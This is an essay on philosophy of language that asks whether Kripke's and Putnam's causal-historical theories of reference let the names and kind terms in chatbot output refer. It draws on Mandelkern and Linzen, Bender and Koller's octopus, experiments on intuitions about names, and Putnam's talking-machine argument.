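# Whether Causal-Historical Theories of Reference Apply to Machines

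## How names and kind terms get their reference

Most people who use the name of Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician who died in 1932, never met him, and many know almost nothing about him. In the 1960s and 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an explanation of how such people still manage to talk about him. On their account, people's use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to an occasion when somebody gave him that name. Accounts of this type are called causal-historical theories of reference. Kripke and Putnam had human speakers in mind, but chatbots now produce names too. A chatbot is a language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of a text, with further training in answering people. Philosophers disagree about whether the explanation also applies to a machine that may have no beliefs or intentions, and so whether "Peano" refers to Peano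 when a chatbot writes it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, set out the problem with three cases. Ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that by chance forms the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student in a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Then a language model produces much the same sentence. Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. The ants' trail is not a claim about anybody, though a passer-by could read something into it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's sentence is more like Luke's or the ants'.

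Ordinary users rarely hesitate to treat the names in a chatbot's output as names of real things. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how the columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two awkward dates. It named almost a dozen camps, and he found that all of them were real and enrolled his children in one. People who complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" a source also assume that its words can refer, since inventing a citation is a fault only if a citation could have picked out a real work. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists nevertheless deny that chatbot output means anything, because several influential views hold that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and they doubt that chatbots have any. Klein's success does not refute them, because he may have supplied the link between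 names and camps himself, much as the passer-by does with the ants.

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for. "Madrid" refers to Madrid and "gold" refers to gold. Nobody can say whether "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is true without settling whom "Peano" stands for. A word's *semantic reference* is what it stands for in a language. The *speaker's reference* is what a speaker means to talk about in using the word on some occasion, and the two can differ. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in January 1970, Kripke imagines two men who see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. In one sense the two men are talking about Smith, since he is the one they are watching, but the name "Jones" as they use it still refers to Jones. Kripke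 returned to the distinction at length in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977).

The question about the chatbot's "Peano" concerns semantic reference. Mandelkern and Linzen frame it this way, as does Koch, who argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that many words in machine-made text refer. One can therefore ask it without deciding whether a chatbot ever means to talk about anyone.

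### Descriptivism and Kripke's argument against it

Before Kripke, the usual answer to how a name gets its referent was *descriptivism*, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke attributed this view to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, though scholars dispute whether he read Frege correctly. In Koch's general statement of the view, competent speakers associate each proper name N with some description D, and N refers to the one thing that fits D, or at least fits it better than anything else does.

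Descriptivism has several strengths, as Kripke readily admitted. If you ask someone whom she means by "Napoleon", she will say something like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". Nobody alive can point to Napoleon, so it is natural to think that this sort of knowledge connects the name to the man. John Stuart Mill had held in the nineteenth century that a name has a bearer but no descriptive content. Dartmouth, for example, could keep its name even if the river Dart changed course and no longer met the sea there. Mill may be right about Dartmouth, but his view doesn't explain how the name is connected to the town. Descriptivists could also explain why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery. Hesperus was the star that people saw in the evening and Phosphorus the star that they saw in the morning, and it took astronomy to show that both were the planet Venus.

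Later descriptivists loosened the requirement. Speakers associate different descriptions with "Aristotle", and any one of them, such as that he taught Alexander the Great, might turn out to be false. John Searle and others proposed that a name is associated with a cluster of descriptions, and that its referent is whatever satisfies enough of them. Kripke thought this version kept the basic idea of the older view and was mistaken for the same reason.

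Kripke's objection, the *argument from ignorance and error*, starts from how little speakers may know about the people they name. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman, then a leading theoretical physicist, may be able to say only that he is "a physicist or something". That description also fits many other people, including Feynman's colleague Murray Gell-Mann. Yet the speaker still uses "Feynman" to refer to Feynman, and can say true or false things about him in particular. Most people are in the same position with Cicero, whom they know only as a famous Roman orator. Some speakers can describe Einstein as the discoverer of the theory of relativity, but can identify that theory only as Einstein's, which makes their description circular.

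Mistaken beliefs pose a further problem for descriptivism. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms yields every truth about the numbers). Kripke imagines that an unknown man named Schmidt actually wrote the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. In that case, the description "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" fits Schmidt. If descriptivism were true, people whose only belief about Gödel was that he proved incompleteness would be using his name to refer to Schmidt, and their sentence "Gödel proved incompleteness" would be true. Kripke judges that they would be saying something false about Gödel.

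Historical cases similar to that of the stolen manuscript support the same conclusion. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered these axioms first and that Peano credited him in a footnote, which readers then ignored. No one concludes that "Peano" has been a name of Dedekind. Likewise, if the first European to land in America was a Norseman, people who know Columbus only for that achievement still do not refer to the Norseman when they say "Columbus."

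A descriptivist can fall back on a description of what other people say, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke replied that such descriptions can pick out the wrong person and are circular. Suppose most people have learned to credit Dedekind, rather than Peano, with the axioms of arithmetic, but one speaker hasn't. The revised description would make this speaker's "Peano" refer to Dedekind, when the speaker actually has an outdated belief about Peano. The description is circular because people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. If each person fixes the reference of "Gödel" by appeal to everyone else's attributions, nothing determines whom any of them refers to.

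P. F. Strawson had suggested a different solution in a footnote: one speaker may borrow a reference from another, so that when I say "Cicero" I could mean "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke liked the idea of borrowing but not the descriptive form Strawson gave it. Suppose a speaker picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator. Years later he misremembers and thinks he got it from Jones, who in fact uses "Cicero" for a German spy. On Strawson's formula, he now refers to the spy. Kripke holds that he refers to the orator, because reference depends on how the name actually reached him, not on how he thinks it did. A speaker can even forget the source of a name entirely and still use it successfully.

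The argument against descriptivism rests on judgments about cases, so it won't persuade someone who doesn't share them. Koch points out that it did not end descriptivism, since Frank Jackson has looked for better descriptions, and Kipper and Soysal argue that a version of the view follows from assumptions its critics share. Still, the simple version, on which a speaker needs an identifying description of the bearer's deeds or qualities, looks very hard to save after the Peano and Columbus cases. A chatbot would also have the worst prospects of referring on that version. As Koch observes, associating a description with a name takes knowledge, and anyone who denies that language models have mental states will also deny that they have knowledge.

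### Baptism and the chain of communication

Kripke's account covers how a name first gets a referent and how later speakers come to use the name with that same referent.

Reference begins with an initial *baptism*. Often the namer points to the thing being named, as when an astronomer indicates a star and says "That is to be Alpha Centauri", or parents name the baby in front of them. Sometimes nobody can point, and the namer uses a description instead. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders. Kripke also discusses Neptune, a planet Urbain Le Verrier hypothesised to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. If Le Verrier named it before anyone had seen it, he used the description "the planet that causes those irregularities" to pick it out.

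So descriptions have a place in the account, but a much smaller one than descriptivists gave them. Le Verrier's description settled which planet the name was for, but it did not become the meaning of "Neptune". He could sensibly have said that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, Neptune would not have disturbed its neighbours. Kripke calls such a word a *rigid designator*, meaning that it stands for the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Nixon" is rigid, while "the US President in 1970" is not, since Hubert Humphrey might have held the office instead.

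After the baptism, the parents talk about the baby to their friends, other people meet him, and the name passes from person to person in what Kripke calls a *chain of communication*. Someone at the far end who has heard the name "Feynman" but could not tell Feynman from Gell-Mann still refers to Feynman, because he belongs to a community that has passed the name along to him. Philosophers call this *reference borrowing*, and the borrower needs very little knowledge to do it.

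Not every causal route from a thing to a word establishes reference. Kripke adds that whoever receives a name must, when learning it, intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. This report will call that requirement the *intention condition*. His example of a failure is someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. A causal chain runs from the emperor to the owner's use of the name, and then to the friends who learn it from the owner, but none of them refers to the emperor when they talk about the aardvark. "Santa Claus" may be a similar case. A chain of some kind connects children's use of the name to a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about him.

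In a single sentence qualified by "I think," Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Readers have since disagreed about whether the borrower needs a positive intention to conform or only has to lack an intention to deviate. This condition is the most awkward part of the account to apply to machines, because a language model can stand at the end of a causal chain as easily as a person can, but it is unclear whether it can intend anything.

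Kripke insisted that he was offering "a better picture" than the descriptivists', not a finished theory. He said this was partly because he was too lazy to work out the details, but he also had more serious reasons. The intention condition mentions sameness of reference, so the account presupposes the notion of reference and cannot define it. He was also unsure that his conditions were sufficient. He imagines a teacher who tells a class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle. The teacher picked the name arbitrarily, but it happens to be the name of his next-door neighbour. A causal chain connects the pupils to the neighbour, but Kripke thought it unclear whether they now have a false belief about him. Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt later revised the account, in part to deal with names that drift from one bearer to another. Anyone who wants to apply it to machines will therefore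 have to fill some of its gaps first.

### Gold, water and elms

Besides names of people, a chatbot writes *natural kind terms*, which are words for kinds that occur in nature, such as "gold", "water" and "tiger". Philosophers had long treated such words as shorthand for lists of properties. Kant, for example, thought that being a yellow metal was part of the concept of gold.

In the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines discovering that gold is really blue and has only looked yellow because of an optical illusion caused by the atmosphere in South Africa, Russia and other mining regions. Newspapers would then report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, has the appearance by which people first identified gold, but it is not gold. Having the familiar marks of a kind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to it.

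Kripke explains kind terms in much the same way as names. In an idealised baptism, someone applies "gold" to the substance that all, or almost all, of the items in a sample are instances of. The "almost all" allows for a few lumps of pyrites in the sample. It is hard to say exactly what a word attaches to on such an occasion. The word then passes from speaker to speaker, and people who have seen little or no gold use it to refer to gold. Kripke knew that this account was artificial, since different peoples may have discovered gold at different times and no one could say which pieces made up the first sample, but he did not think this mattered much.

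Putnam reached similar conclusions independently and published them in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He challenged two assumptions that philosophers had held together. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

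Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, with inhabitants who speak English. The liquid in its lakes and oceans looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but instead of H₂O it is a compound with a long, complicated formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth at that time, has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, while his duplicate's refers to XYZ. Their psychology is the same, so the difference in reference comes from the liquid around them.

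Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, against the objection that the word covered both liquids until chemists narrowed its meaning. His argument rests on how people explain the word. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this, and finding out whether something is the same liquid can take a great deal of science. An Englishman of 1750 who called a bucket of XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that no one at the time could detect. This argument depends on a realist view of science, on which later theories better describe the things that earlier theories were already about. Putnam acknowledges this and allows that a committed antirealist will not be persuaded.

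Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Even so, when he used the words, "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that if a speaker who knows this little points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false. He could not have been wrong unless "beech", as he used it, already referred to beeches.

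Other people make up for his ignorance. Putnam calls this the *division of linguistic labour*. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some know how to test whether a piece of metal is gold. All of them need the word "gold", but only the testers need to know the test, because the rest can rely on them. *Deference* is using a word to mean whatever other speakers or the experts mean by it. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and complains that philosophers had thought of all words as hammers, which one person can use alone. He did not claim that every word involves this division of labour. "Chair" does not, and "water" did not in 1750, when there were no experts on water to defer to.

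Twin Earth and the elms both support *semantic externalism*, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Oscar's reference is settled by his surroundings, and reference to elms by the speaker's community. Putnam's slogan was that meanings "just ain't in the head". The causal-historical theory is one form of externalism. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). That slightly exaggerates, given the descriptivists whom Koch mentions, but most philosophers do hold the view. Externalism has shaped the debate about machines because, if reference doesn't depend wholly on what is in a speaker's head, a machine's lack of experiences and beliefs does not by itself show that its words fail to refer.

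### Where a language model gets its words

On a causal-historical theory, a word's reference depends on how the speaker acquired it. How a language model acquires its words is well documented, at least in outline.

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages, as the main source of training text, to which developers add books, academic papers, computer code and encyclopedias. Companies seldom publish a full breakdown of their training data, but one is available for Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, of which 85.3% come from Common Crawl. People have traditionally written nearly all of the text in such collections, although a growing share of the text on the web is now machine-made.

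*Tokens* are the pieces into which a program splits text before training. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by joining characters that often occur side by side, then joining the resulting chunks, until it has roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most tokens are whole words, but an uncommon surname such as "Peano" may be split into two or three. Each token has an arbitrary number, which the model maps to a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these vectors so that tokens from similar contexts end up with similar vectors. As the model processes a sentence, it also revises each vector based on the neighbouring words, so "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than next to "money".

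The longest stage of training is *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token the writer used and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal settings, to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model gives "Peano" a high probability after "the Italian mathematician Giuseppe" and a low one after "add a pinch of". During this process, no one shows the model a person and tells it his name. Many current models also train on images, audio and video, but most of what they learn about a figure like Peano surely still comes from writing.

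A model straight out of pretraining continues texts and is not yet very good at answering questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenisation, pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning as the stages for a current chatbot. Midtraining is more prediction, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Developers usually then train the model with feedback. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes preference tuning, in which people rank the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that would rank highly. The makers of "reasoning" models use a further round of reward-based training to get the model to write out intermediate steps before answering.

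These later stages change how a model uses its vocabulary much more than they add to it. Most of the names it can produce come from pretraining data, which stops at a cutoff date. A name that parents give a baby after that date can reach the model only through text it receives during use, such as a user's message or a web search result. That text does not change the model's parameters, so the model loses the name when the conversation ends, unless the system has saved a note of it or the developers include the text in later training.

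## The argument that training text passes reference on

Mandelkern and Linzen wrote their paper to answer an argument that is much older than language models. Applied to a model trained only on text, the argument is that the model's word "apple" cannot refer to apples. The model has never seen or tasted an apple, and it could not sort apples from oranges. It receives and produces only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string does not determine what the string stands for.

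### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, considers someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry would lead to more words the learner does not know, and never to anything the words are about. Scholars do decipher lost scripts under conditions nearly as bad, but they already speak another language and know what sort of things people write about. Someone learning a first language from the dictionary would have neither advantage. Harnad thought that a program that only manipulates symbols was in the same position. He called the question of how its symbols could get a meaning of their own the *symbol grounding problem*.

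He also drew on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle had imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Even if his answers fooled native speakers, he would not understand a word of them. Harnad inferred that any meaning the symbols have is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads, like the meaning of the symbols in a book. He proposed starting with the senses. A machine would form internal copies of what its sensors pick up from horses, learn which features separate horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to things with those features. It could then use words it had already grounded to define new ones, such as "zebra" as a horse with stripes.

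Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks, which include language models, as symbol systems. The dictionary is still a fair comparison for a model that learns from text alone. His remark about books, though, supports the case for reference. The name "Peano" in a printed history of mathematics refers to Peano, though nobody thinks the book understands it. One can agree with Harnad that such symbols make a poor model of a mind and still hold that the words on a chatbot's screen refer.

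Thirty years later the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the doubt to language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding), they imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

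The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, it can only send something that has followed similar messages before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" She may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea which things in the world her words stand for.

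Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people use them. Formally, it is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. A second relation pairs each expression with its standing meaning in a language such as English. They argue that a system cannot learn either relation if it is trained only on form, meaning marks or sounds with nothing outside language to accompany them. They compare such a system to a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of programs running. Nothing in the code would teach the model what a program does when it runs.

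The story has turned out to be a poor forecast of performance. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the bear question, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives usable advice. This does not quite refute Bender and Koller, because they exempted systems trained on more than form, and today's chatbots are also trained on human feedback and often on pictures.

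In any case, the octopus argument concerns what a system can learn, and a word can have a reference that its user never learned. Putnam had not learned to tell elms from beeches, yet his "elm" referred to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen separate the two questions in a footnote to an early draft. They ask whether a model's words stand in the relation to things that Bender and Koller say the model cannot learn. The octopus could not pick out a coconut, but it got the word "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts.

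Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus's messages do not make sense on their own, and that the castaway makes sense of them. But they reach this conclusion by defining meaning in terms of communicative intent, which the octopus's messages lack or at least do not match. A conclusion about intent does not settle what the word "coconut" refers to in English.

### The reply from the history of words

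Mandelkern and Linzen's reply takes the externalist arguments about human speakers and applies them to the model. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's word can refer to a thing even if the person has no experience of the thing, could not recognise it, and has no substantive beliefs that correctly single it out.
2. What the word needs instead is the right kind of history, a causal chain that leads from this use of it, through other people's uses, back to the thing.
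3. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind, and the model's own uses of them may continue those histories.
4. So the fact that a model has only text to go on does not show that its words fail to refer.

Luke, the logic student who sends the text message about Peano, illustrates the first premise. Suppose he first heard of Peano from an article consisting entirely of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is then false of Peano but true of Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined the referent, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his text message would be correct. Mandelkern and Linzen judge that the message is about Peano and is wrong. So reading one false sentence was enough to let Luke refer to Peano, even though he could not tell Peano apart from Gödel.

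Luke also has some trivial beliefs, such as that "Peano" is a name for Peano. He may assume that Peano's contemporaries called him that, and this assumption may pick the man out. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a reply from Kripke. If contemporaries had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and the names we use had come later, Luke's assumption would be false, but he would still be referring to Peano.

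The ants' trail at the picnic lacks the history that connects Luke's message to Peano, although the two have almost the same shape and neither the ants nor Luke have met him. Luke's use of "Peano" goes back to the article, then to earlier writers, and eventually to people who knew the man. The ants' marks would have had the same shape if Peano had never lived.

A language model trained on the article that Luke read might produce the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The causes of that sentence can be traced too. Peano's family and colleagues used his name, other people wrote about him, their writing eventually led to the article, and the model got the name from the article. On this view, the mistake in the objection from form is to treat the training text as bare shapes. The model received shapes that people had already used to refer, and a shape's history can fix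 its reference even if the user, like Luke, has no access to that history and is mistaken about where it leads.

The third premise includes "may" because not every causal chain passes on reference. In Kripke's example, someone gives the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark. A causal chain connects this use of the name to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore also required speakers to intend to use a name with the same reference as the people they learned it from, and a model may be unable to form that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen call it a tricky question whether the chain from Peano to the model is of the right kind, and they say they have no decisive considerations either way. In an early draft, they asked whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the published paper, they ask more directly whether the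 chain itself is good enough. The change leaves room for a model to refer without belonging to such a community.

Their positive evidence is that chatbots converse in ways that look linguistically ordinary, which makes them look closer to Luke than to the ants. This is weak support on its own, because the ants' trail also looks like ordinary language, if only for one sentence. They also consider an objection that would exclude the models: a person may count as a user of "elm" only if he is ready to draw some of the usual inferences, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Putnam himself thought that competent speakers must know a stereotype of this sort. Their reply is that inferences connect words with other words, and those are the connections that a language model is best placed to pick up from text.

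So the argument removes an objection, but Mandelkern and Linzen say twice that it does not prove that models refer. They claim that anyone who still denies that models refer has to find a fault in the chain, since a lack of contact with apples or with Peano is not enough.

### Do people judge these cases as Kripke did?

The first premise depends on a judgment about who Luke is talking about, and Luke's case copies the structure of Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt. In each, the speaker's only belief about the bearer of a name is true of somebody else. For three decades philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would share Kripke's verdict. *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) tested this assumption on students. It predicted that Westerners would be more likely than East Asians to side with the causal-historical theory, because psychologists had reported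 that Westerners attend more to causes when they classify things and East Asians more to similarities.

They used answers from 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all reading in English. Each student read four stories. One retold Kripke's story of the stolen proof, with a speaker called John who has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. Another story had the same structure but concerned Tsu Ch'ung Chih, a Chinese astronomer. The other two followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which the familiar description fits nobody.

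Students scored one point each time they gave Kripke's answer to the two stolen-credit stories, for a maximum of 2. Western students averaged 1.13 and Chinese students 0.63, so the Western students gave Kripke's answer about 57% of the time and the Chinese students about 32%. On the Jonah stories the averages were 1.23 and 1.32, and the difference was not statistically significant. Machery and colleagues suggested that these stories may have been too long, or that students in both places were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about no one. They did not claim to have shown that attention to causes explained the gap on the other stories. They concluded that philosophers cannot assume that everyone shares their judgments about reference.

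The Western figure deserves as much attention as the gap. Kripke wrote as if his verdict were obvious, but only a small majority of these American students agreed with it.

Later studies mostly found a similar pattern, though their results varied a lot. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 13 studies, including the original, with 4,691 participants and almost 9,000 answers. The shares of answers in line with the causal-historical theory were as follows.

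| Stories included | Westerners | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 58% | 50% |
| Gödel stories in the original design | 55% | 36% |
| Gödel stories with a reworded question | 66% | 39% |

The last row concerns a complaint that the original question was ambiguous. "Whom is John talking about?" might mean whom John believes he is talking about, or whom the reader, who knows about the theft, would take him to be talking about. Some critics added that the question does not distinguish speaker's reference from semantic reference. When experimenters made it clear that they wanted the reader's own view, more Westerners agreed with Kripke, though van Dongen and colleagues had only six such tests. They also found large differences between studies, which no single design feature could explain in both groups, and were not surprised that one recent replication did not find the cultural gap.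 They suggest that people may be able to judge names by either history or description, and may shift between the two according to context.

Other researchers doubt that the stories measure judgments about reference. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, argue that experimenters should look at how people use names instead of asking for their opinions about reference. They had participants produce sentences containing the names, and report results that count "decisively" against classical description theories. They also asked participants to judge whether sentences were true. After reading that Tsu Ch'ung Chih had stolen the discovery for which he was famous, 81% of an American group accepted that he was a thief and a liar. That sentence would be false if his name referred to whoever made the discovery.

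Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, found a problem with this result too. They kept the structure of the stories but replaced the names with invented words for tools and games, which presumably apply to things because of their function or rules. In one story, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, when the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Of about a thousand British participants, 69% accepted that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light, which would count as the causal-historical answer if the word were a name. The figure for the matching story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih was 84%. Most participants gave this kind of answer in ten of the twelve tool and game stories. Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants may just be repeating what the narrator told them, though they do not claim to have shown it. A descriptivist could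 also say that readers of the Gödel story now associate the name with a new description, "the man who stole the proof".

Names did make some difference. In the version closest to Kripke's own story, 74% gave his answer for "Gödel", compared with 49% for the tool word and 31% for the game word. But if much of the agreement comes from how the stories are told, it is poor evidence for any theory of names, and the cultural gap may reflect something other than reference.

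Mandelkern and Linzen say that Kripke and Putnam *refuted* the older picture, which sounds too confident given the experiments. A reader who thinks John's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt should also think that Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel. Before saying whom a model's "Peano" refers to, she would want to know what the model believes, if it believes anything. She would therefore reject what the first premise says about beliefs.

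The part of the premise about experience holds up much better. Whether respondents in the experiment take John to be talking about Gödel or Schmidt, they allow him to refer to a man he has never met, heard or seen. The Gödel story is also only one piece of evidence among several, as Stanley (2008) complained in *What Kripke Should have Said*, on a philosophy blog soon after the debate began. In the cases of the elm and the beech, or Feynman and Gell-Mann, the speaker has no identifying description to offer, rather than one that fits the wrong thing. The Gödel experiments did not test such cases.

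### Putnam against the talking machine

Externalism by itself does not support the view that machines refer. Putnam did as much as anyone to establish externalism, and in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he argued that a machine that can only converse does not refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen took their ants from this chapter. In Putnam's version, a single ant crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam says the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him.

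*The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle behind the chapter as a "causal constraint" that a word refers to a thing only if a suitable causal link connects them. Putnam mainly used it to argue that brains in vats cannot refer to real trees, because they have had no contact with them. He also considers a computer in the course of this argument.

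Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Putnam uses the game to test whether the partner's words refer to things as ours do, and calls this a Turing test for reference. He thinks a machine's words could fail to refer in this way even if the judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. He imagines a machine that plays the game perfectly but has no eyes, ears or body, and no provision for connecting any. It can talk beautifully about the scenery of New England, but it could not recognise an apple tree or a cow in front of it. Two such machines could go on fooling each other for ever, even if the rest of the world disappeared.

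According to Putnam, human talk about apples is connected to apples by *language entry rules*, which take people from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and *language exit rules*, which take them from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to going out and buying some. The machine has neither. It turns sentences into other sentences, which Putnam calls "syntactic play". People who take it to refer are applying their own conventions to its output, as they do when they see Churchill in the sand.

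He then considers the reply that the machine does have a causal link with apples. The programmers had seen apples and put their knowledge into the machine, so they would presumably have written a different program if there had been no apples, whereas the ant would have traced the same line if Churchill had never existed. Putnam finds this link too weak, partly because it is logically possible, though wildly improbable, for the same machine to exist in a world without apples. More importantly, in his view, the machine is insensitive to whether apples continue to exist, since its output would be the same if they all vanished tomorrow.

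Neither reason is very convincing if one accepts the causal-historical account of names. Luke's state of mind could also, by some fantastic accident, have arisen in a world without Peano. Kripke and Putnam answered that sort of point when they held that reference depends on a word's actual history. As for continued existence, people who had not heard that Peano died in 1932 went on using his name as before, and they were still referring to him. A language model also does not depend on its designers' knowledge of apples in the way that Putnam's machine did. It is linked to apples through a vast number of sentences in which people used the word "apple" to talk about them, which is much more like a chain of communication than anything Putnam considered.

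His point about entry and exit rules is harder to answer. Putnam could not recognise an elm, but he could recognise a tree, point at one, and ask a gardener what kind it was. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met other people. The externalist examples all concern speakers who are ignorant about one thing and in ordinary contact with many others. A speaker can borrow any particular word without contact with its referent, but it does not follow that he could borrow all of his words this way at once. A descriptivist can make a similar point. She allows John to refer to someone he has never met, but she may insist that the words in his description, such as "man" and "proved", connect at some point with things he has encountered.

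### Izzy and total isolation

Mandelkern and Linzen give an example that bears on this, although they do not present it as an answer to Putnam's machine. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He becomes a competent user of it, writing things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and responding fairly normally to what appears on the screen. Mandelkern and Linzen presume that most people would say he has joined our speech community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, the chain through other people's words is enough for reference, even for someone with no other contact with the world outside the chamber.

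They offer no evidence about what most people would say, and the history of the Gödel case is a reason to be careful with such presumptions. Still, the judgment is hard to resist. It would be strange, and cruel, to read Izzy's plea and decide that the words meant nothing because he had never seen a door.

It is less clear what Izzy shows about machines, because he has much that a language model may lack. He has a human brain, and he presumably feels hunger and discomfort and wants to get out. Anyone who thinks that reference requires a mind, or an intention to use words as others do, can grant that Izzy refers without granting anything about the model. Izzy has no sensory experience of horses from which to build up the word "horse", so the example is evidence against Harnad's remedy as a condition on reference. But because it leaves the rest of human psychology in place, it does not show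 whether a machine could refer without that psychology as well.

Izzy also has something close to Putnam's entry and exit rules, although his depend on other people. If apples vanished, someone could tell him, and he would stop asking for them. When he asks to get out, someone can open the chamber. Putnam's machine could receive such a message too, but as Putnam describes it, nothing it says is connected to the world in this way. A pretrained model run by itself to continue a piece of text is closer to Putnam's machine, while a chatbot that takes requests and gets corrections from its users is in this respect closer to Izzy.

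Philosophers and computer scientists had drawn similar distinctions before. In *Societal Grounding Is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone criticised engineers who thought that connecting a system's words to sensor data would give them meaning. They argued that people come to mean the same thing by a word partly through perception and partly through their dealings with one another. Mandelkern and Linzen read them as holding that externalism did not secure reference for the words of the language systems of that time but could in principle do so for later ones. On their view, a machine with a camera would also have to take part in the exchanges through which speakers keep their use of words aligned before its own words could refer.

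In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), which is mainly about understanding, Patrick Butlin asked whether machines could have the concepts that human words express. In his view, a bare language model cannot, because it performs only linguistic tasks and so has no use for representations of anything else. A chatbot may have tasks that concern the world outside language, such as booking a table for a user. It can then share the concepts of the people it talks to, even concepts of things it has never perceived, much as Putnam shared the concept of an elm. Mandelkern and Linzen summarise this as the claim that externalism vindicates reference for chatbots but not for language models.

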